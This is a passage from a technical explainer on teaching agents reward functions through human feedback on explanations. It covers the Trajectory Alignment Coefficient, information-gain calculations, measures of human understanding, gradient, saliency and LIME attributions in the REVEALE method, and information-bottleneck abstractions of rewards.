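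Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues measured both accuracy and workload in a study of 11 reinforcement learning practitioners. The participants chose between pairs of reward functions for an agent that must find food and water on a small grid. They aimed to match an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories, which the researchers had generated from the task's performance measure. When participants saw only the reward functions and the ranking, they picked the one that led to better policies 65% of the time. This rose to 93% when they also saw the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, and to 95% when a plot also showed where a reward function's ranking differed from the expert's. Average workload, on a scale from 1 to 7, fell from 3.19 to 1.96 with the coefficient and to 1.83 with both the coefficient and the plot.

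The average time fell by about half with the coefficient and by 40% with the plot, but with so few participants neither difference was statistically significant. The times also leave out the work of ranking the 12 trajectories, which could cancel out the saving if an expert had to do it for each new task. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), people received repeated feedback from the coefficient while they designed reward functions for a simulated lunar lander. With the feedback, their reward functions performed better and they reported less workload, but the task remained labour-intensive.

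### A worked example in bits

Suppose the four reward functions for the self-driving car, R1 to R4, are equally likely. The uncertainty, or entropy, is −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each function. Here it equals 2 bits. The expected gain from an answer is the entropy before it minus the average entropy after it.

In the simplest case, the car shows the attributions of one candidate, and the tester approves them only if they are exactly right. The tester approves with probability 1/4, which leaves no uncertainty, and rejects with probability 3/4, which leaves three equally likely functions and an entropy of log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits. The expected gain is 2 − (0.75 × 1.585) ≈ 0.81 bits.

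Ranking R3's attributions against R1's separates R3 and R4 from R1 and R2, for the reasons given in the previous section. Either answer leaves two functions, so the gain is 1 bit. Ranking R3 against R4 yields only 0.81 bits on average, because the attributions of R1 and R2 are both closer to R3's than to R4's, so the ranking separates only R4 from the rest. An exact explanation identifies the right function and yields the full 2 bits.

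The table adds invented times for each answer:

| Answer | Expected gain | Time | Gain per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve or reject one explanation | 0.81 bits | 5 seconds | 9.7 bits |
| Rank two explanations (even split) | 1 bit | 10 seconds | 6 bits |
| Supply the exact explanation | 2 bits | 60 seconds | 2 bits |

Exact feedback is the most efficient per answer but the least efficient per minute. With these times, to identify the right function with certainty, the tester would need to supply one exact explanation (60 seconds), rank two well-chosen pairs (20 seconds) or judge an average of 2.25 single explanations (about 11 seconds).

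The advantage of approval disappears when there are many candidates. With 1,000 equally likely reward functions, the tester would almost certainly reject the first one, and the expected information gain would be about 0.01 bits. A ranking that splits the candidates evenly would still give 1 bit.

An answer is also less informative when the agent can predict it. If the tester makes no mistakes, the expected gain equals the entropy of the answer. Suppose earlier feedback has already given R3 a probability of 90%, and the car shows R3's attributions. An answer with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of information, so approval carries only 0.15 bits, while rejection, which has a probability of 10%, would carry 3.32 bits. The expected gain is (0.9 × 0.15) + (0.1 × 3.32) ≈ 0.47 bits. REVEALE always presents the most probable reward function for approval, so each approval reduces ambiguity less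 as the agent becomes more certain, although it may still reassure the tester.

Mistakes reduce the gain too. If the tester picks the wrong explanation in 10% of rankings, an even split yields 0.53 bits on average instead of 1.

### Measuring what a person has understood

Some explanations improve the reward only by helping a person teach, so researchers also measure what the person learned from the explanation. Sanneman and Shah proposed four tests in 2021. The person describes in their own words how the agent makes decisions, selects and weights the relevant features from a list, picks the best of several trajectories, or demonstrates the behaviour they think the agent's reward favours.

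*An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI* uses two measures that developed from this work. For feature ranking, the person puts the features in order of importance. The score is the overlap between their pairwise orderings and the agent's:

FR = |W_H ∩ W_A| / |W_H ∪ W_A|

W_H is the set of the person's orderings, such as "lava matters more than distance", and W_A is the set of the agent's. On the lava grid, the weights from largest to smallest magnitude are standing on lava (8), being next to lava (2), distance to the goal (1) and each step (0.05). These four features form six pairs. If a person's only mistake is thinking that distance matters more than being next to lava, they get five pairs right. The two sets share those five orderings and contain seven different orderings in total, so the score is 5/7 ≈ 0.71.

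For best demonstration, the person shows the behaviour that they think would earn the most reward. The score is one minus the normalised regret:

BD = 1 − (R(ξ*) − R(ξ_H)) / (R(ξ*) − R(ξ₋))

R is the agent's reward function, ξ* is the best possible demonstration, ξ_H is the person's and ξ₋ is the worst possible. On the lava grid, the direct route has a reward of −10.2 and the detour −13.3. If the worst route has a reward of −40.2 (an invented figure), a person who demonstrates the detour scores 1 − 3.1/30 ≈ 0.90. The 2021 version of the formula divided the regret by R(ξ*) alone, which fails when rewards are negative. The detour would score 1 − 3.1/(−10.2) ≈ 1.30, higher than the best route's score of 1.

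One explanation can score better than another on one of these measures and worse on a different one. Suppose one person sees a list of the features in order of importance, without numbers. They learn the correct order but guess that the weight for being next to lava is −4 instead of −2, so they wrongly choose the detour. Another person watches the agent take the direct route. They can repeat the route, but they wrongly conclude that the agent gives more weight to distance than to being next to lava.

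| Explanation | Feature ranking | Best demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Features in order of importance | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Demonstration of the best route | 0.71 | 1.00 |

In a 2023 thesis, Sanneman tested whether such measures capture one kind of understanding or several. The thesis proposes four metrics for how closely a person's reward function matches an agent's, for cases where researchers cannot observe the person's reward function directly. Sanneman ran an experiment with human participants and applied factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few underlying quantities to explain why some scores rise and fall together. The analysis found two components. Feature alignment is how similar the person's features and weights are to the agent's, and policy alignment is how similar the behaviours are that the two reward functions lead to. McKinlay and colleagues relate these components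 to two broader needs in value alignment, representing people's values appropriately and prioritising among them in a way people accept.

This result is a reason to report both kinds of score. Sanneman and Shah suggested in 2021 that researchers could also add their four scores into a single total. That total would be similar for the two explanations in the table and would hide the difference between them.

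The two kinds of score have also diverged in practice. In the information bottleneck study, 51 people completed a grid navigation task and 47 completed a task involving coloured samples. They saw simplified maps of a reward function that lost varying amounts of information about the reward. In the grid task, both scores fell as the maps lost more information. In the colour task, feature ranking scores fell in the same way, but best demonstration scores had no significant relationship with information loss. The researchers note that the colour task used more complex visualisations, so the participants may have understood what was valuable without being able to plan a route from it.

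### From understanding to a better reward

These scores compare the person's understanding with the agent's current reward, which may be wrong. A person could get full marks on both measures for R1 by predicting that the car will ignore dogs, but the car would still have R1 afterwards.

The reward improves only if the person notices the error and gives feedback that corrects it, and the learning algorithm uses that feedback. Any of these steps can fail. For example, someone who sees that the car ignores dogs might respond by recording another owner walking a dog, which would change nothing. A reward can also improve without the person understanding it well. A tester may recognise the better of two attributions without being able to predict how the car would drive under either.

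Sanneman and Shah's 2021 paper proposes ways to measure understanding but does not test whether better understanding improves teaching. Mahmud and colleagues measured how feedback on explanations changed the reward, but not the time or workload. The information bottleneck study measured understanding and workload, but its participants did not teach the agent anything. A direct test of whether explanations improve teaching would assign people a reward to teach, give only some of them explanations, and compare the returns of the resulting policies after equal teaching time, with time spent reading explanations counted as teaching time.

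## Feature attributions: gradients, saliency maps and local linear models

Few experiments compare kinds of explanation by how much they improve a learned reward. Mahmud and colleagues made the most direct comparison in their work on REVEALE. They tested three kinds of feature attribution (gradients, saliency maps and LIME) on the same tasks, with the same amounts of training data and feedback.

### Gradients, saliency maps and LIME

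A gradient explanation is ∂R(s)/∂φ(s), the rate at which the reward changes as each feature increases. For a linear reward, R(s) = w·φ(s), the gradient is the weight vector w in every state. A saliency map is |∂R(s)/∂φ(s)|, the same rates without their signs, so weights of −8 and +8 both appear as 8.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) fits a simple linear model around one state and uses its coefficients as the explanation. It needs only the inputs and outputs of the reward function, so the function can take any form. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, describe the steps. LIME samples cases near the case of interest, ξ, and computes the function's output for each one. It then fits the linear model, giving each sample x the weight

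exp(−‖x − ξ‖² / 2ν²)

so that closer samples count for more. The width ν sets the size of the neighbourhood. If it is very large, one linear model has to approximate the whole function.

When the reward is linear, a linear model fitted to the features themselves recovers the weights exactly, so Mahmud and colleagues treat LIME and the gradient as the same explanation in that case. The standard version of LIME for tabular data instead sorts each feature's values into bins and records only whether a sample falls into the same bin as ξ. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that the average coefficients for a linear function are still proportional to the gradient, but each feature has its own factor. For some values of ν, a feature's factor is zero, so the explanation leaves that feature out even if it is important.

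LIME and the gradient differ more when the reward is a neural network. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that a continuous version of LIME gives the same explanation, in expectation, as averaging the gradients at random points near the input. LIME therefore describes the reward's average slope around a state, whereas the gradient is the slope at that state alone.

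### Features that are absent from the state

An attribution could instead report each feature's contribution to the score, which is the feature's weight multiplied by its value. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) distinguishes gradients, which describe how the output responds to a tiny change in the input, from contributions, which describe a feature's effect relative to a baseline, such as zero. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) notes that a feature's contribution goes to zero as its value does.

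This matters when a feature never appears in the training data. The table gives an example from the first section's lava grid, for a square two steps from the goal and next to lava. It compares the true reward with a wrong one that gives +8 for standing on lava.

| | Distance | On lava | Next to lava | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature value | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Contributions, true reward | −2 | 0 | −2 | −0.05 |
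| Contributions, wrong reward | −2 | 0 | −2 | −0.05 |
| Gradient, true reward | −1 | −8 | −2 | −0.05 |
| Gradient, wrong reward | −1 | +8 | −2 | −0.05 |

The contributions are identical because the agent is not standing on lava, so the lava feature is zero and contributes zero whatever its weight. The gradients differ, so a tester can reject the wrong reward at a square without lava. The explanation also lists lava, so the tester does not have to think of it beforehand.

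Some versions of LIME give scores that behave like contributions, meaning a feature's weight multiplied by its value. For a linear model of text, *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) finds that each word's LIME coefficient is about 1.36 times its contribution, so a word missing from the document scores zero. In an experiment in *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021), LIME gave zero to a region of black pixels although the function had high weights there. To reveal the weight on lava, LIME has to sample states in which lava is present.

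When the reward is not linear, gradients can miss features that affect it. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 and becomes flat at x = 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though the output is different at x = 0. Similarly, a neural network's gradient at a square without lava may not predict how the reward changes when the agent steps onto lava.

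### The REVEALE loop

Researchers had used explanations to train other models before REVEALE. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2017) trained classifiers while constraining their input gradients. *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (2020) added a person who checks each prediction and its explanation. It mainly targeted correct predictions with wrong explanations, as with the self-driving car in its training data. For reward functions, *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* had used gradients only for diagnosis. In one grid task, the gradients showed that a learned reward depended mostly on the state after a move and hardly at all on the state before it.

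REVEALE uses the attributions to change the reward. Its algorithm, called iterative learning and verification, works as follows:

1. The agent computes a posterior over reward functions from the trajectory rankings D and selects the most probable one.
2. The tester chooses test states from the training data, or the agent picks them at random.
3. At each test state, the agent shows its reward and the attribution.
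4. The tester approves or rejects the explanation. The agent adds each approved explanation to a set of feedback, C.
5. After a rejection, the tester gives exact feedback if they can, and ranked feedback otherwise. If the tester can't tell which of two explanations is better, the agent can offer more alternatives.
6. Once it has gone through all the test states, the agent computes a new posterior from D and C, selects the most probable reward function and starts the tests again. It stops when its reward function passes them all.

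In the earlier workshop paper, Mahmud and colleagues also have the agent keep the best reward function found so far and its test score. The score combines how well the function fits the training data with how closely its explanations match the ones the tester approved or preferred.

Each piece of feedback becomes a constraint on the reward function R. Let X_R(s) be the explanation that R produces at state s, and let D(·,·) measure the distance between two explanations. If the tester supplies the exact explanation X_O(s), R must satisfy

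D(X_O(s), X_R(s)) = 0

If the tester ranks explanation X₁(s) above X₂(s), R must satisfy

D(X₁(s), X_R(s)) < D(X₂(s), X_R(s))

For linear rewards, the experiments use cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of two vectors. The second condition then becomes w·(x₁ − x₂) > 0, where x₁ and x₂ are the two gradient explanations scaled to length 1. Ranking two explanations cuts the space of weights in half, as ranking two trajectories does.

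In the car example, the gradients of R3 and R1, scaled to length 1, are (−0.58, −0.58, +0.58, 0) and (−1, 0, 0, 0) for pedestrian, dog, both and object. If the tester prefers R3's explanation, the weights must satisfy

0.42w₁ − 0.58w₂ + 0.58w₃ > 0

R3 and R4 both give about 7.3, R1 about −4.2 and R2 about −5.8, so the ranking eliminates the same two functions as it did with straight-line distances. The condition does not include w₄, the weight on harmless objects, so the ranking cannot separate R3 from R4.

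### The loss for neural networks

Searching the posterior of a neural network under many strict constraints takes too much computation. For neural networks, Mahmud and colleagues replace the constraints with penalties and train the network to minimise

L = L_D + λL_E

L_D is the negative log of the Bradley-Terry likelihood of the trajectory rankings, L_E is the explanation loss, and λ sets how much the explanations count. At λ = 0 the method learns from trajectories alone. With exact feedback, L_E is the sum of the distances between the network's explanations and the tester's. With ranked feedback it is

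L_E = −Σ log [ exp(−αD₁) / (exp(−αD₁) + exp(−αD₂)) ]

where D₁ is the distance from the network's explanation to the one the tester chose, D₂ is the distance to the other one, and α is a constant. This has the same form as the Bradley-Terry model, with closeness to an explanation in place of a trajectory's score.

The penalty uses more of the information in a ranking than the strict constraint does. In the earlier example, R3 is ranked above R1. With straight-line distances and α = 0.1, R3 has D₁ = 0 and D₂ = 14.1, for a loss of 0.22. R4 has D₁ = 10 and D₂ = 17.3, for a loss of 0.39. Both satisfy the constraint, but R3 has the lower loss.

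### What one exact explanation reveals

For linear rewards, Mahmud and colleagues prove that a single exact gradient explanation removes all the ambiguity. The gradient of w·φ(s) is w, so a tester who supplies it specifies every weight. Cosine similarity does not determine the overall scale, but scale does not affect which policy is best. Approving a gradient explanation has the same effect, since REVEALE stores it as exact feedback. Because the gradient is the same at every state, further exact explanations add nothing.

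An exact saliency map gives the size of every weight but no signs. With d features, up to 2^d reward functions fit it, and a second map from another state would not reduce the number. Features with zero weight have no sign to guess, so R3's saliency map, (10, 10, 10, 0), leaves 2³ = 8 possibilities. The training data eliminate some of these. The car stopped for the owner with dogs, so driving on must have scored less than −1 there, and four combinations remain:

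| Pedestrian | Dog | Both | Lone dog | Lone pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | −10 | +10 | stops | stops |
| −10 | −10 | −10 | stops | stops |
| −10 | +10 | −10 | drives on | stops |
| +10 | −10 | −10 | stops | drives on |

The first row is the intended reward, and the second leads to the same behaviour in these cases. The other two rewards give the car 10 points for driving on when it meets a lone dog or a lone pedestrian.

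An exact explanation counts as one answer but contains far more information than a ranking. If a tester sets each of five weights to one of 256 levels, the explanation carries 40 bits, the same amount as 40 perfectly chosen rankings. The proof shows that the tester can transfer the whole reward function in one answer, but only if the tester can already write it down.

### How many rankings are needed

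Mahmud and colleagues also give a formula for ranked feedback. To reduce ambiguity by x% on average, they state, it is enough to rank

k = log₂(1 / (1 − x/100))

random pairs of gradient explanations. A 90% reduction would take 3.3 rankings and a 99% reduction 6.6, however many features there are. The formula comes from Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, who derived it for rankings of trajectories. It follows if every ranking halves the set of remaining reward functions.

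The first random ranking does halve the set, but later ones usually remove less. Let δ be the angle between a wrong list of weights and the true one. A random cut through the origin falls between them with probability δ/π, and a truthful ranking then eliminates the wrong list. The wrong list therefore survives k rankings with probability (1 − δ/π)^k. With two features and all directions equally likely, δ/π is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the average share of directions that survive is

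∫₀¹ (1 − u)^k du = 1/(k + 1)

A 90% reduction with two features therefore takes 9 rankings, not 3.3, and a 99% reduction takes 99.

A random cut rarely separates the true weights from others close to them, so wrong reward functions near the true one are harder to eliminate. The error arises because Brown, Goo and Niekum assume in their proof that wrong reward functions are spread evenly across the possible cuts, which would make them all equally easy to eliminate. For example, two random cuts divide the circle of directions into four slices with an average size of one quarter of the circle. The true direction is more likely to lie in a large slice than a small one, so the slice that remains averages one third.

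With many features, most random directions are nearly at right angles to the true one. Each ranking then eliminates most candidates with a probability close to one half, and the formula is more accurate. Applying the same survival probability to ten features gives the last column of this table:

| Rankings | Remaining, by the formula | Remaining, two features | Remaining, ten features |
|---|---|---|---|
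| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 25% | 14.2% |
| 9 | 0.2% | 10% | 0.7% |

Even with ten features the formula becomes too optimistic as rankings accumulate, because the surviving candidates are increasingly those close to the truth.

*Query by Committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992) found the same pattern in a simpler problem, where a learner tries to locate a hidden number by asking whether it lies above or below various guesses. More and more random guesses fall outside the range that is still possible, so the error after k questions shrinks only in proportion to 1/k. The paper's remedy is to draw several candidates that fit all the answers so far and ask a question on which they disagree, which makes the error fall exponentially.

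REVEALE does something similar when it draws the alternative reward function from its posterior. Suppose there are two features and the agent draws both candidates at random from the remaining directions. The cut lies midway between them, so it always falls inside the remaining range. The first ranking leaves half the range on average, and each later one leaves an average of 7/12 of what remains. Four rankings therefore leave ½ × (7/12)³ ≈ 9.9%, while random cuts need nine rankings to get that far. To get the full benefit, the agent would have to update its posterior after every ranking, but REVEALE updates it only after a whole round of tests.

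A large reduction in ambiguity may also leave the important error in place. *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm* (Freund, Seung and colleagues, 1997) describes a learner with two unknown numbers. If it asks only about the first number, it can halve the set of possibilities with every question, but its predictions will stay poor because it learns nothing about the second. A car could likewise use all its rankings to refine its weight for pedestrians without learning what to do about dogs.

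### Five test domains

Mahmud and colleagues tested REVEALE in five small simulated domains. In each one, the training data hide something the agent needs to know.

| Domain | Intended behaviour | Problem in the training data | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaterWorld | Avoid water | Water is always in the same places | Linear |
| DogWalk | Stop for pedestrians and dogs | Dogs appear only with people | Linear |
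| LavaLand | Reach the goal without touching lava | There is no lava | Linear |
| AVNav | Choose safe, comfortable roads | Roads with good mobile reception tend to have bad accident records | Neural network |
| CoinRush | Collect coins and avoid enemies | Coins and enemies always have the same colours | Neural network |

The training trajectories came from imperfect solutions to each task. All results are averages over 60 random seeds, with a new data set for each seed.

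The researchers tried 2 to 2,048 trajectories and 2 to 512 ranked pairs of explanations, then chose amounts at which accuracy had levelled off. These were 1,024 trajectories and 256 rankings for neural networks, and 128 trajectories and 64 rankings for linear rewards.

The figure of 64 is far higher than the formula implies. If every ranking halved the ambiguity, seven would remove more than 99% of it. The candidates in the experiments came from a posterior already shaped by the trajectories, so their explanations were not random, and many rankings may have repeated information from earlier ones. Mahmud and colleagues caution that the assumption of random explanations may not hold in practice.

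The next table gives the average return in the test environments, with the worst case in brackets. Higher numbers are better. The last row shows the average return of a policy based on the true reward.

| Explanation and feedback | WaterWorld | DogWalk | LavaLand | AVNav | CoinRush |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (trajectories only) | −6.33 [−7.1] | −4.19 [−6.8] | −7.72 [−7.8] | −6.20 [−24.0] | 0.00 [0.0] |
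| Gradient, exact | 2.00 [2.0] | −2.01 [−2.1] | −2.50 [−2.5] | −4.08 [−4.5] | 29.34 [29.3] |
| Gradient, ranked | 2.00 [2.0] | −2.01 [−2.1] | −2.50 [−2.5] | −4.41 [−4.7] | 29.11 [17.7] |
| Saliency, exact | 2.00 [2.0] | −15.6 [−23.0] | −5.50 [−5.5] | −4.94 [−5.7] | 28.34 [17.7] |
| Saliency, ranked | 2.00 [2.0] | −15.6 [−23.0] | −5.50 [−5.5] | −4.51 [−4.8] | 28.57 [17.0] |
| LIME, exact | 2.00 [2.0] | −2.01 [−2.1] | −2.50 [−2.5] | −4.29 [−4.8] | 29.34 [29.3] |
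| LIME, ranked | 2.00 [2.0] | −2.01 [−2.1] | −2.50 [−2.5] | −5.07 [−5.5] | 29.34 [29.3] |
| True reward | 2.00 | −2.00 | −2.50 | −3.58 | 29.34 |

In the three linear domains, gradient explanations brought the agent to within 0.01 of the best possible return, whether the feedback was exact or ranked. With 64 rankings, a tester who can only say which of two explanations is better could therefore do as well as one who can write out the weights. LIME gives the same explanation as the gradient when rewards are linear, so its identical results in these domains are not independent evidence.

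Exact gradient feedback worked better than ranked gradient feedback with neural networks. In AVNav, exact feedback closed 81% of the gap between learning from trajectories alone and the true reward, while ranked feedback closed 68%. In CoinRush, the two averages were close, but the worst case was 17.7 with ranked feedback and 29.3 with exact feedback.

The size of the improvement depends on how the researchers built each task. In the later paper's CoinRush, an agent without explanations earned nothing, but in the workshop version it earned 33.3 out of a possible 35, which left little for explanations to improve. So the order of the methods is more informative than the size of the gaps between them.

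Mahmud and colleagues also counted how often the agent avoided risky states in the three linear domains. Agents trained with gradients or LIME avoided all the water and lava, but those trained with ranked feedback entered risky states 11% of the time in DogWalk. Their average return there was just 0.01 below the best possible, which is hard to reconcile with the domain's large penalty for entering these states, unless the best policy sometimes enters them too. Agents trained with saliency maps were safe only in WaterWorld, and agents trained on trajectories alone were not safe in any domain.

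### When an explanation makes the reward worse

In DogWalk, the agent performed worse with feedback on saliency maps than with no feedback on explanations. The workshop paper reports the same pattern, with average returns of −13.5 with saliency feedback and −6.1 without feedback on explanations. Exact and ranked saliency feedback gave identical results, so the problem was the explanation itself, not how precisely the tester could respond to it.

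Saliency maps do not solve the problem because they lack signs, and the car example suggests why they make it worse. Without feedback, the agent might divide the penalty of 10 evenly among the pedestrian, the dog and the combination, with −3.3 for each. It would then stop for a lone dog, by luck. A saliency map of (10, 10, 10, 0) rules out this even split. The weight for a dog must be either −10 or +10, and if the agent picks the wrong sign, it earns points for driving on when it meets a dog.

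In WaterWorld, by contrast, the agent already has information that something about the wet squares is bad. It only has to determine whether the cause is the water or the location, which a saliency map can show. Saliency feedback achieved the best possible return in WaterWorld and a nearly optimal one in CoinRush, where the agent must learn to ignore colour.

Information about magnitude is useful on its own if the agent already has the signs right. *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) uses this difference between sign and magnitude. Its method assumes that a person's preferences stay the same while the importance of each feature changes with the context. For example, someone may always prefer safety to efficiency, but the distance to a stove matters only when the stove is hot. The robot asks separate questions about importance, so it does not need to relearn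 the direction of the preference. With simulated users, the method needed a tenth as many preference queries as the alternatives to reach the same accuracy, and the 12 participants in a user study were able to teach it their own preferences.

### Why LIME did worse with rankings in the navigation task

In AVNav with exact feedback, LIME did nearly as well as the gradient (−4.29 against −4.08). With ranked feedback, it had the lowest return of all the explanations (−5.07), but this was still better than the −6.20 without explanations, and the worst case improved from −24.0 to −5.5.

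Mahmud and colleagues attribute the drop to the neighbourhood that LIME samples. An exact LIME explanation gives the agent correct information about the reward at many states at once. But a ranking shows only which of two explanations is closer to the right one, and both may be wrong. When the agent moves its reward function towards the preferred explanation, it also adopts that explanation's errors. Gradient feedback constrains the slope at one state, whereas LIME feedback constrains the average slope over many states, so the errors can spread to all of them.

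This account fits the AVNav results but not the CoinRush results, where ranked LIME explanations led to the best possible return and ranked gradients did slightly worse. In the workshop version of CoinRush, however, ranked LIME explanations did worse than no explanations (32.0 against 33.3). The weakness therefore seems to depend on the task. Varying only the neighbourhood's width would test the account directly.

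LIME also takes more computation than a gradient, which requires no sampling. *Right for the Right Reasons* notes that LIME's sampling and fitting can become prohibitively slow when training requires new explanations for a whole data set at each step.

### Known features and error-free testers

The features in REVEALE's experiments represent things a person can recognise, such as lava, dogs or potholes. A gradient can reveal a wrong weight on lava only because the designers gave the agent a lava indicator, even though it was always off during training. If the agent's input is only pixels, the explanation has no "lava" entry for a tester to check.

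Language models have a similar difficulty, since their inputs are pieces of words called tokens. Gradient attributions are possible there, but researchers have used them for other purposes. *Grad2Reward* (2026) uses a language model to judge a whole response, then computes how strongly each token's numerical representation influenced the judgment. It divides the reward among the tokens in proportion to their influence, which gives the model in training more detailed feedback. However, no person checks the attributions, so the method does not correct a judge that rewards the wrong things.

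REVEALE's proofs assume that every ranking is correct and that the tester and the agent measure the similarity of explanations the same way. Mahmud and colleagues report no experiments with human testers. For linear rewards, a single wrong ranking gives the intended reward a probability of zero, and no later feedback can restore it. If a tester's mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one in 64 rankings is 47% at a 1% error rate and 96% at a 5% error rate. A mistake may do little damage when the two explanations are almost equally good, since reward functions very close to the intended one will remain possible, but the damage could be serious if the tester misreads a sign.

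The loss for neural networks tolerates errors better, because a wrong ranking adds a penalty that correct rankings can outweigh. The workshop paper describes the same soft version as a prior over reward functions, so this version could also replace the strict constraints for linear rewards. Mahmud and colleagues (2024) list two items of future work: guarantees for critics of varying accuracy, and more informative tests that would reduce the number of questions.

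## Weights, abstractions and named concepts

For a linear reward, a gradient explanation is the full list of weights. Mahmud and colleagues proved that one exact list removes all the ambiguity, assuming the tester can check every number. Checking them gets harder as the list grows, so researchers have looked for shorter explanations that give a person most of the same understanding.

### The full list and two ways to shorten it

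Sanneman and Shah call the full list the direct reward function. Feature subsets and abstractions are the two shorter versions. The table shows an invented reward function for a car and an abstraction of it. The reward function scores a route by adding up eight weighted features, which the abstraction combines into three groups. Each group's weight is the average of its features' weights.

| Feature | Weight | Group | Group weight |
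|---|---|---|---|
| Passing close to a pedestrian | −10 | Endangering someone | −9 |
| Passing close to a cyclist | −9 | Endangering someone | −9 |
| Passing close to a dog | −8 | Endangering someone | −9 |
| Hitting a pothole | −4 | Jolting the passengers | −3 |
| Braking hard | −3 | Jolting the passengers | −3 |
| Turning sharply | −2 | Jolting the passengers | −3 |
| A minute of driving | −1 | Losing time | −1 |
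| A minute of waiting | −1 | Losing time | −1 |

A person has to compare weights in pairs to learn how the car trades features off against each other. With d features there are d(d − 1)/2 pairs, so eight features give 28 pairs and three groups give 3. The full list is also easy to misread, because a weight doesn't show how often its feature occurs. A minute of driving has one of the smallest weights, but the car loses 10 points on a ten-minute drive, more than it loses for passing close to a dog.

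Suppose one person sees the three groups and another sees a subset with the three largest weights (pedestrian, cyclist and dog). Each tries to predict which of three routes the car will take:

| Route | Actual score | Score from the groups | Score from the subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: passes close to one dog, 10 minutes of driving | −18 | −19 | −8 |
| B: three potholes, 12 minutes of driving | −24 | −21 | 0 |
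| C: two potholes, 12 minutes of driving | −20 | −18 | 0 |

The car takes route A. The person with the subset expects it to take B or C, since nothing on their list counts against either. The person with the groups correctly ranks A above B but wrongly expects the car to prefer C, because the group average understates the penalty for a pothole. A different subset of dogs, potholes and minutes of driving would reproduce all three scores exactly, but it would leave out pedestrians.

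Like a subset, an abstraction can hide the error a tester needs to find. If a car has learned weights of −13.5 for pedestrians, −13.5 for cyclists and 0 for dogs, the average is still −9, and its abstraction looks the same as the one above. Approving three group averages puts three linear conditions on eight weights, leaving a five-dimensional set of reward functions that fit. Approving a subset of three weights also leaves five dimensions, but the tester knows which weights are still unchecked. Showing the range beside each average (−9, from −10 to −8) would expose the car that ignores dogs, but the tester would have more numbers to read.

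### What people understood from each explanation

Sanneman and Shah tested a broad range of explanation techniques on human participants in *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022). They varied the complexity of the reward function, defined as its number of features, and measured participants' understanding and workload.

Rewards with more features increased participants' workload and reduced their understanding. Direct information about the reward was effective at every level of complexity, but participants reported more workload when they received all or nearly all of it. Abstractions supported understanding better than every other technique except direct information. With complex rewards, abstractions were also associated with lower workload and better participant ratings.

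In 2021 the same researchers expected explanations that list features to work best when the reward and the environment are simple. The later experiments only partly support this, since direct information remained effective as the number of features grew. At the sizes tested, the main disadvantage of the full list was the effort of reading it, although the usual objection is that people will not understand it.

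Sanneman's 2023 thesis reports a series of experiments that also varied task complexity, the number of tasks a person had to do at once when the explanation arrived, and team complexity, the number of agents sharing the work. The combined results pointed to the same trade-off between complete information and workload. Abstractions were a promising compromise if they suited the domain, context and user. Participants rated scenarios more favourably when there were more agents. Sanneman suggests that several agents with simple, separate plans may be easier to interpret than a few agents with complicated ones.

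The best type of explanation for a tester probably depends on how often they have to read it. Someone who approves a final reward once can reasonably read the full list. In a process like REVEALE's, the reward changes after every round, so the tester would have to read the list again each time.

### Choosing the groups with an information bottleneck

An abstraction needs someone to decide which features belong together. *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI* automates this choice. The information bottleneck is a method for compressing data while keeping what is useful for predicting something else. It looks for the compressed version Z that will

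maximise I(Y;Z) − βI(X;Z)

For a reward function, X is the set of features, Y is the reward and Z is the group that the explanation assigns to X. Mutual information, written I(·;·), is the number of bits of information that one quantity provides about another.

- I(Y;Z), the informativeness, is how much the group reveals about the reward.
- I(X;Z), the complexity, is how much the group reveals about the original features. It is zero if everything is in one group.
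- β sets the price of complexity. A higher β leads to fewer, broader groups.

The study also measures distortion, the average squared error when someone predicts the reward from the group alone:

D = (1/n) Σ (Ŷ(Z) − Y)²

Here n is the number of cases and Ŷ(Z) is the best prediction for the group, which is its average reward. In the car example, let X be a single event of one of the eight kinds, all equally likely, and let Y be its weight. The four explanations in this table run from the full list to a single average:

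| Explanation | Complexity | Informativeness | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight features | 3 bits | 2.75 bits | 0 |
| Seven features, with driving and waiting merged | 2.75 bits | 2.75 bits | 0 |
| The three groups | 1.56 bits | 1.56 bits | 0.5 |
| One group for everything | 0 bits | 0 bits | 11.9 |

Merging driving and waiting loses no informativeness, because they have the same weight. Every further merger reduces informativeness and complexity by the same amount. At β = 0.5 the formula gives 1.25 for the full list, 1.38 for the seven features and 0.78 for the three groups, so the seven features score highest. At β = 1.1 all three scores are negative, and the single group scores highest with 0. The three groups never score highest, because each feature has one exact weight. Intermediate groupings can score highest when the link between features and reward is noisy.

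Bits also don't measure how far apart two rewards are. If pedestrians and potholes swapped groups, so that passing close to a pedestrian counted as a jolt, the complexity and informativeness would stay at 1.56 bits, but the distortion would rise from 0.5 to 6.5.

The researchers also propose a more practical rule, which is to decide how much workload is acceptable, find the complexity that corresponds to it, and minimise distortion at that complexity. With three groups in the car example, the lowest possible distortion is 0.40. Reaching it requires moving sharp turns into the group for lost time, because their weight of −2 is closer to the −1 for lost time than to the weights for potholes and hard braking. This grouping is slightly more accurate, but "sharp turns and minutes" has no natural name. The study avoided this problem by showing groups as coloured regions on a map instead of describing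 them in words.

### Distortion, complexity and people

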